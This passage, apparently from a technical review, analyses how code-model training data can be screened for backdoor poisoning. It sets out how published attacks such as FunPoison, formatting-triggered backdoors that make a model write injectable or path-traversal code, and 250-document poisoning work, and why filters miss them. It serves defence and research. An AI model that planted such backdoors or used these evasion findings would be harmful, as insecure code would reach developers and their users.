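$$F = 1 - \frac{r(1-R)(1-q)}{(1-r)\,q}$$

A screener can use this formula when a paper reports recall and the remaining poison but not how much clean data was lost. Xiao and colleagues also give the false positive rates in their appendix, and these match the formula's results.

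| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Remaining data still poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 6% | 8.9% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 42% | 5.1% |
| KillBadCode | 41% | 24% | 7.9% |
| DeCoMa | 54% | 43% | 8.2% |

DeCoMa did only slightly better than deleting functions at random, which would have left the poisoned share at 10%. Both KillBadCode and DeCoMa removed a large part of the clean data, and models fine-tuned on what remained still performed worse than the model had before fine-tuning.

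Activation clustering had the best result in the table, although the paper's main text describes KillBadCode and DeCoMa as the stronger filters. It did poorly at other poisoning rates, so a screener who does not know the rate could not rely on it. At 1% poisoning, it flagged 13% of the poisoned functions and 14% of the clean ones. At 50%, it flagged 15% of the poisoned functions and 65% of the clean ones, and removing them raised the poisoned share from 50% to 70.8%.

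KillBadCode probably did worse here than on dead code because FunPoison varies its fragments and takes them from ordinary code, so the fragments' scores are unlikely to accumulate on a few tokens. Some of FunPoison's developers also helped develop KillBadCode and DeCoMa, so a badly configured filter is a less likely explanation for the result than usual. No one outside the group has repeated the comparison yet.

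### Static analysis, a trained detector and rewriting

Xiao and colleagues also tried CodeQL, a tool that searches code for patterns associated with bugs and security flaws. They ran 33 of its Java rules, including all those for redundant and dead code, on 984 poisoned programs and their clean originals. The poisoned and clean versions produced the same alerts. All of them came from one rule, which warns about unhandled number-format errors and flagged 4.3% of programs.

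The researchers then assumed that the defender knows about FunPoison and can train a detector on labelled examples. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on 100,000 functions, half of them poisoned. The detector flagged every clean function in the test as poisoned and had an accuracy of 10.39%.

An accuracy of 10.39% is strange. If half the test set was poisoned, a detector that flagged everything would be right 50% of the time. If this one wrongly flagged every clean function, it must have caught only about 21% of the poisoned ones, and reversing all its answers would give an accuracy of nearly 90%. A simpler explanation is that about 10% of the test functions were poisoned and the detector flagged every function. Either way, the result is better evidence about this detector's training than about whether a detector could work. A larger model or a different training set might do better.

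Another option is to have a language model rewrite each file to remove the poison without changing what the code does. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct removed FunPoison from only 7% of 500 poisoned samples, and GPT-4 from 6%, although GPT-4 had removed watermarks from 90% to 100% of samples in the DeCoMa tests. Both models date from 2023, so a current model might do better, especially if its instructions described what to remove.

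The paper gives times of 76 seconds for CodeLlama and 70 seconds for GPT-4, without specifying whether these are per file. They probably are, since the DeCoMa tests took about 36 seconds for a sample of roughly 500 tokens. At 70 seconds each, rewriting 100,000 functions one after another would take 81 days. Running many copies of the model at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

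Automatic formatting is much faster, but it changes only the code's layout. Models trained on reformatted poisoned data still performed worse than the original model.

### Limits of the FunPoison results

Xiao and colleagues applied FunPoison only to Java. Other languages would need their own checks that the added code is harmless. The method can modify only functions that have a suitable place for the extra code, and 80.3% of the functions in this collection had one. The "100%" poisoning rate in their tests therefore means that about 80% of functions were poisoned.

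All the experiments involved fine-tuning. The researchers leave open whether the method would work when a company trains a model from scratch on a very large corpus or uses reinforcement learning. In pretraining, one owner's dataset may be a tiny share of the data a company collects. The risk is greatest for a team that fine-tunes on one dataset from one source.

The researchers claim only that the removal methods they tried were too inaccurate, damaging or resource-intensive to be useful, not that FunPoison is impossible to remove. They recommend that owners disclose the poisoning in a dataset's documentation or licence, so a screener should read these before running any filter and check whether the owner offers a clean copy for training. This would not help against a saboteur, who has no reason to disclose the poisoning.

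### When the formatting is the trigger

Dead code is an awkward trigger for a code generator because developers have no reason to type it. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses formatting as the trigger instead. Many programmers use tools that automatically format their code in a standard style, and 68% of the popular Python projects the researchers examined require one. If a developer's code is in the attacker's chosen style, the poisoned model completes it with a security flaw.

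In this attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model wrote vulnerable code when completing real Python scripts relevant to each flaw.

| Vulnerability | Poisoned model, chosen style | Poisoned model, unformatted code | Original model, chosen style |
|---|---|---|---|
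| Failing to check input properly | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Giving access to files outside a permitted folder | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Running a user's text as a system command | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Letting users hide scripts in web pages | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Letting a user's text alter a database query | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The attack also worked on Llama 3.3 70B, a 14B DeepSeek model and CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat. It was less consistent on a random selection of real scripts. With the chosen style, the main model wrote vulnerable code in 83.2% of cases for the web-page flaw but only 1.0% for the database flaw.

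The backdoor also lowered the model's benchmark scores. The original model's Pass@1 was 85.4% on HumanEval and 90.5% on MBPP. The five poisoned versions scored an average of 6.0 points lower on HumanEval and 7.6 points lower on MBPP. The version with the database flaw lost 11.6 points on HumanEval, so someone who compared it with the original might notice that something was wrong.

The defences that Tran and colleagues tried had limited success:

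- Adding instructions to write secure code lowered the attack's success by at most 0.4 percentage points.
- Further fine-tuning on about 8,000 secure scripts, tested on the CodeQwen model, left success rates between 60.2% and 97.8%.
- BEEAR, a form of training intended to remove backdoors, left rates between 57.8% and 93.4% on the same model.
- SVEN, which steers a model towards secure code, reduced the rate to about 20%, but the share of its output that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.
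- CodeShield, a scanner for generated code, found none of the vulnerable code for three of the flaws and about 74% for system commands.

None of these defences screens training data, and screening would not help against this kind of model poisoning. If an attacker used poisoned files to try to teach a model the same association, a screener could reformat the whole training set in one style. The model would then have no difference in style to learn from, but the insecure code would still be in the data. Tran and colleagues did not test this.

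Their tests used CodeQL to decide which completions were vulnerable, so a developer who ran the same checks on the model's output would have found every flaw counted in the table. But *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) used an attack called CodeBreaker to show that static scanners can miss vulnerabilities that an attacker has deliberately disguised.

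## Setting the threshold, handling flagged files and counting the cost

The published scores come from datasets that researchers poisoned themselves, usually in 1% or 5% of the examples. A screener faces an unknown and probably much lower poisoning rate. The screener therefore has to convert the scores before using them to predict how many files a filter would flag and how many of those would be poisoned.

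### What an F1 score allows

At a poisoning rate *r*, a filter that flags every file has an F1 score of 2*r* / (1 + *r*). This baseline is 0.095 at a 5% poisoning rate, 0.020 at 1% and 0.002 at 0.1%. ONION with CodeGPT scores 0.09, which does not beat the baseline at 5%.

Tsai and colleagues do not report DePA's false positive rate, but a little algebra recovers it for any assumed recall, *R*:

$$F = \frac{r}{1-r}\left(\frac{2R}{F_1} - R - 1\right)$$

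The table applies this formula to DePA's average F1 scores at a 5% poisoning rate. The false positive rates are arithmetic, not measurements.

| Assumed recall | False positive rate if F1 is 0.28 (default threshold) | False positive rate if F1 is 0.45 (best threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 13% |
| 80% | 21% | 9% |
| 60% | 14% | 6% |
| 40% | 8% | 2% |

A filter with an F1 score of 0.28 could therefore catch every poisoned program and flag more than a quarter of the clean ones, or miss most of the poisoned programs and flag far fewer clean ones. Precision varies much less. It is between 16% and 22% in every row of the 0.28 column, so roughly one flagged program in five or six was poisoned.

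### Precision at realistic poisoning rates

Flagging a file multiplies its odds of being poisoned by the ratio of recall to false positive rate. When KillBadCode looked for a single name token in C functions, its recall was 100% and its false positive rate was 3.81%, a ratio of about 26. At the experiment's 1% poisoning rate, a flag therefore raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 26 to 99, giving a precision of 21%.

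Sun and colleagues report a precision of 96.42% for the same test, which is consistent with roughly equal numbers of clean and poisoned functions (the calculated precision for that mix is 96.3%). ONION's reported precision on the same defect data fits a different mix, with three to five clean functions for each poisoned one. The reported precisions therefore can't be used to rank the methods or to predict how many flags would be correct in a real dataset.

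The next table shows how precision changes as poison becomes rarer. It uses KillBadCode's results for the single name token and for renamed variables, and DetBadCode's for grammar-generated dead code, all on C functions. For DePA, it uses the earlier estimate of 63% recall and 15% false positives, which came from short Python exercises. All the precision figures are calculated rather than measured.

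| Poisoning rate | KillBadCode, name token | KillBadCode, renamed variables | DetBadCode, dead code | DePA, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 18% | 72% | 18% |
| 1% | 21% | 4.1% | 33% | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 250 files in 10 million | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.01% |

In the last row, KillBadCode would flag about 381,000 clean files along with the 250 poisoned ones, even for the name token. For half of the flagged files to be poisoned, its false positive rate would have to be 0.0025%, about 1/1,500 of the rate Sun and colleagues measured.

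Even these figures are optimistic because they assume recall stays the same at very low poisoning rates. Scaling up the earlier invented example to ten million files, 250 of them poisoned, gives totals of 40 for `rb` and 3,000 for the harmless token `hex`. The trigger would almost certainly fall outside the top ten, so recall would be close to zero.

### How few poisoned files may be enough

The figure of 250 comes from research on general language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents,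 which contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. These were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the number of documents mattered far more than their share of the training data.

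Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further experiments. In the first, they resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

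If the same holds for code, a larger corpus is harder to screen, because the number of clean files that a filter flags grows with the corpus while the number of poisoned files an attacker needs stays about the same. Doubling the corpus would then halve the filter's precision.

There are several reasons for caution in applying the number to code:

- Gibberish and a change of language are simple target behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a model would learn to insert vulnerabilities into code, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples.
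- Training on clean data afterwards gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. An appendix also reports that the pretraining attacks did not survive post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant.
- The triggers were strings that clean text would hardly ever contain, so the clean documents did not teach the model anything that contradicted the backdoor. In the code-search attack on the word "file", by contrast, clean examples that contained the word weakened the association, and the poisoning rate mattered a great deal.

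The experiments also don't show that 250 poisoned documents would get past a filter. Each document contained hundreds of random tokens, which would stand out even in a filter that computes one perplexity per file, while a few lines of dead code are much harder to detect.

The closest evidence on code is *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), which reports successful attacks at very low poisoning ratios on three code tasks, with no loss of performance on clean inputs. This is a reason to take low rates seriously, although a low ratio in one dataset does not show that the same number of poisoned examples would work in datasets of different sizes.

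The gap between 100 and 250 documents also suggests that a filter can be useful without finding every poisoned file. If an attacker planted 250 files and the attack failed with 100, a recall of 60% would be enough. DePA's estimated recall of 63% would leave about 93 poisoned files. Other researchers measured a recall of 18% to 29% for KillBadCode on newer triggers, which would leave between 178 and 205. This margin is unreliable, because an attacker can plant more files and nobody has measured the equivalent numbers for dead code.

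### Innocent dead code in real projects

Programmers' own dead code is an obvious source of false alarms, and it is common. Developers of one industrial PHP application deleted 2,740 dead files, about 30% of the files in a subsystem. In an industrial .NET system, about a quarter of the methods were dead, counting each method once across all its versions. In four other programs, between 5% and 10% of methods were unreachable. The 45.3% figure for CodeNet's Java programs, mentioned earlier, comes from contest entries that nobody had to maintain.

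These percentages measure different things. *DCE-LLM* distinguishes unused code from unreachable code, while *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) treats "unused code", "unreachable code" and "lava flow" as alternative names for dead code. A count of dead methods also gives little information about how many files contain one.

More importantly, most of this code is whole methods or files that the rest of the project no longer uses. A screener looking at one file often can't tell that a method is dead, because the code that calls it could be in another file. The triggers in the published experiments are instead blocks inside working functions, behind conditions or loop ranges that keep them from ever running. None of the counts above measures how often programmers write such blocks themselves.

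That missing figure would largely determine the precision of a check for impossible conditions. Suppose 1% of clean files contain an impossible condition. In a corpus of ten million files, a perfect checker would flag about 100,000 clean files along with 250 poisoned ones, so its precision would be 0.25%. A screener can estimate the real share by running the checker on a few thousand trusted files before scanning the corpus.

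Recent edits don't reliably show that code is in use, so a screener who trusted every recently edited block would trust some dead code. The JavaScript paper cites a case study of an industrial .NET web application in which 48% of the changes to dead methods were unnecessary, for example because developers later removed those methods.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged file. If a person reads every flagged file, the number of flags has to fit the time available. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each file can read about 1,200 in a 40-hour week. For a corpus of ten million files, that allows a false positive rate of about 0.012%, far below anything in the published tests. If a program deletes the flagged files, the screener can accept a higher rate as long as the remaining data is good enough for training.

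Published sweeps of the settings are a starting point for choosing a threshold. In Sun and colleagues' tests of KillBadCode, recall stopped improving once the method selected ten tokens, while false positives kept rising with every increase up to 25. Yuan and colleagues varied DetBadCode's cut-off for how strongly a token must be associated with a label. False positives fell as the cut-off rose from one to five standard deviations, but recall dropped sharply above three. Both tests used data with far more poison than a pretraining corpus is likely to contain.

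A screener can measure the false positive rate directly by running the filter on trusted clean files. If the filter flags none of *n* such files, the screener can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 2,000 files can therefore show only that the rate is below 0.15%. Useful precision in the ten-million-file example requires a rate below 0.0025%, and establishing that would take 120,000 clean files with no false alarms. The clean sample should not include files used to train the filter or choose its settings.

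A screener can estimate recall by planting known triggers in a copy of the corpus. If the filter catches all 100 planted files, recall for that kind of trigger is probably above 97%. For KillBadCode, the number of planted copies of each trigger also matters, because planting 10,000 copies would produce a reassuring result that does not apply to an attack with 250.

Reading a random sample of the files that passed is much less informative. If 25 of 950,000 such files are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has less than a 3% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

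### What the scanning costs

The table compares the work that DePA's line-by-line scoring and ONION's token-by-token scoring require for two files. The counts are calculated by assuming ten tokens per line and no accompanying description.

| File | DePA, model passes | DePA, tokens processed | ONION, model passes | ONION, tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 lines | 27 | 7,020 | 271 | 72,900 |
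| 200 lines | 200 | 398,000 | 2,001 | 4,000,000 |

Scoring lines instead of tokens reduces the work by a factor of about ten. But a file of 200 lines still needs 57 times as much work as one of 27 lines, though it is only about seven times as long. A model that processes text from left to right can reuse its calculations for everything before the removed line or token, which would roughly halve the work in both methods.

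Tsai and colleagues report that DePA processed 5.47 APPS programs per minute on two RTX 4090 graphics cards. These programs average about 27 lines, and a million similar files would take about 127 days at that rate. The 3.98 billion file records that remained after Tu and colleagues removed duplicates would take nearly 1,400 years, and many source files are much longer than 27 lines. A company could finish sooner by dividing the work among thousands of cards, but it would still have to pay for the same amount of computation.

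The paper's total processing times for DePA appear to cover only a twentieth of the programs in the two larger datasets, which would make DePA look much faster than it is. Scanning all of APPS at the reported speed would take almost 27 hours.

At roughly 1,100 to 9,300 functions per minute, KillBadCode would take between 2 and 15 hours to process a million functions. The hardware may have differed, so the comparison with DePA is not exact, but DePA is so much slower that only KillBadCode looks practical as a first pass over a large corpus.

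### What to do with a flagged file

Deleting the whole file is the simplest response, and low precision matters less for deletion than for manual review. In the ten-million-file example, KillBadCode would delete about 1,500 clean files for every poisoned one if its recall held up, but this would remove less than 4% of the corpus.

The greater danger is that the deleted files may have something in common. If one of KillBadCode's ten tokens is part of the name of an uncommon library, the training set could lose nearly all its examples of that library while the model's average benchmark score barely changes. A screener should check which projects, libraries and languages lose the most files, as well as the total number deleted.

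Deleting only the suspicious line keeps more data but can leave the target behaviour in place. For example, a poisoned file might contain a dead loop as the trigger and an insecure encryption setting as the target. If the filter deletes only the loop, the file becomes an ordinary example of insecure code, and the model may learn to suggest that setting whether or not the trigger is present. Line deletion works better for poison without a target behaviour, such as FunPoison's fragments, if the filter finds the whole fragment.

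Rewriting each flagged file with a language model could in principle remove both parts, but in the FunPoison tests it was slow and rarely removed the poison.

The screener can also check the flagged files a second time. Sun and colleagues suggest training a model on the data that passed KillBadCode and using it to predict the label of each flagged example. The screener returns the example to the dataset if the prediction matches its existing label and deletes it otherwise. They report that this reduced false positives in all four of their tasks, but they do not give the new rates.

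Their other results allow a rough estimate of how many poisoned examples this check would restore. After filtering out the single-token attack on the defect data, the retrained model classified about 62% of normal functions correctly and labelled 27% of functions with the trigger as sound, the label the attacker wanted. If the model performs the same on flagged functions as on the test functions, the check would restore about 511 of the 824 clean functions that KillBadCode flagged, but also 59 of the 219 poisoned ones. On the duplicate-code data, where the model was much more accurate, it would restore only about 14 of 901 poisoned examples.

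This check depends on labels that are either right or wrong. It would be hard to use on code-generation data, because a clean model can solve a problem correctly with a program quite different from the one in the dataset.

### A two-stage example

A fast filter can narrow a corpus to few enough files for a slower, more accurate check. For example, a corpus might have one million Python files of about 27 lines each, 250 of which contain a dead-code trigger. The first stage is a pooled filter like KillBadCode, with an assumed recall of 90% and false positive rate of 5%. Sun and colleagues measured a similar false positive rate, 4.69%, for grammar-generated dead code in Python. They measured 100% recall, but even 90% may be too high when poison is this rare.

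The screener could then delete everything the first stage flags or pass it to a second stage. The second stage could be DePA, with the estimated recall of 63% and false positive rate of 15%, or a classifier trained to recognise unreachable code, with an assumed recall of 95% and false positive rate of 1%. The complete DCE-LLM system did slightly better than this on contest programs, but real projects are likely to be harder. The example also assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently, and all its results are calculated rather than measured.

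| Procedure | Files flagged at the end | Poisoned files among them | Poisoned files left in the data | Clean files lost if all flagged files are deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 50,213 | 225 | 25 | 49,988 |
| First stage, then DePA | 7,640 | 142 | 108 | 7,498 |
| First stage, then classifier | 714 | 214 | 36 | 500 |

DePA would take about 6.4 days to check the 50,213 files flagged by the first stage, compared with 127 days for the whole corpus. Deleting all the flagged files would lose 42,490 clean files that DePA would keep, but DePA would also keep 83 poisoned ones. A developer who has plenty of similar code would do better to delete all the flagged files.

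The classifier would save more clean files and put back only 11 poisoned ones. Its final list would have a precision of 30%. At two minutes per file, a person could read that list in about 24 hours, compared with about 255 hours for the DePA list.

Independence is more plausible for the classifier than for DePA. KillBadCode and DePA both rely on perplexity, so if one flags an unusual but harmless file, the other is more likely to flag it too. DePA would then save fewer clean files than the table suggests. A classifier or range checker checks whether the code can run, which has less to do with how surprising the code is.

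The result depends most on the recall of the first stage, because the second stage checks only the files that the first stage flags. If the first stage caught only 25% of the poisoned files, as in the outside tests on newer triggers, the classifier would confirm about 59 of them and 191 would remain in the corpus. Running the classifier on every file would avoid this problem where the corpus is small enough. With the same assumed error rates, it would catch about 238 of the 250 poisoned files in the million-file example but flag nearly 10,000 clean ones.

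Some poison may get through any of these procedures, so developers also need a way to investigate problems after training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) introduces CodeTracer, which traces malicious completions after users report them. Its experiments use 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub and eight backdoor attacks, with 100 malicious completions standing in for user reports. Tracing cannot prevent the first insecure suggestion, but it lets an investigator start from a known bad output instead of searching for an unknown trigger. To allow tracing, developers should keep the exact training set, a record of where each file came from, and the files that the filters removed.
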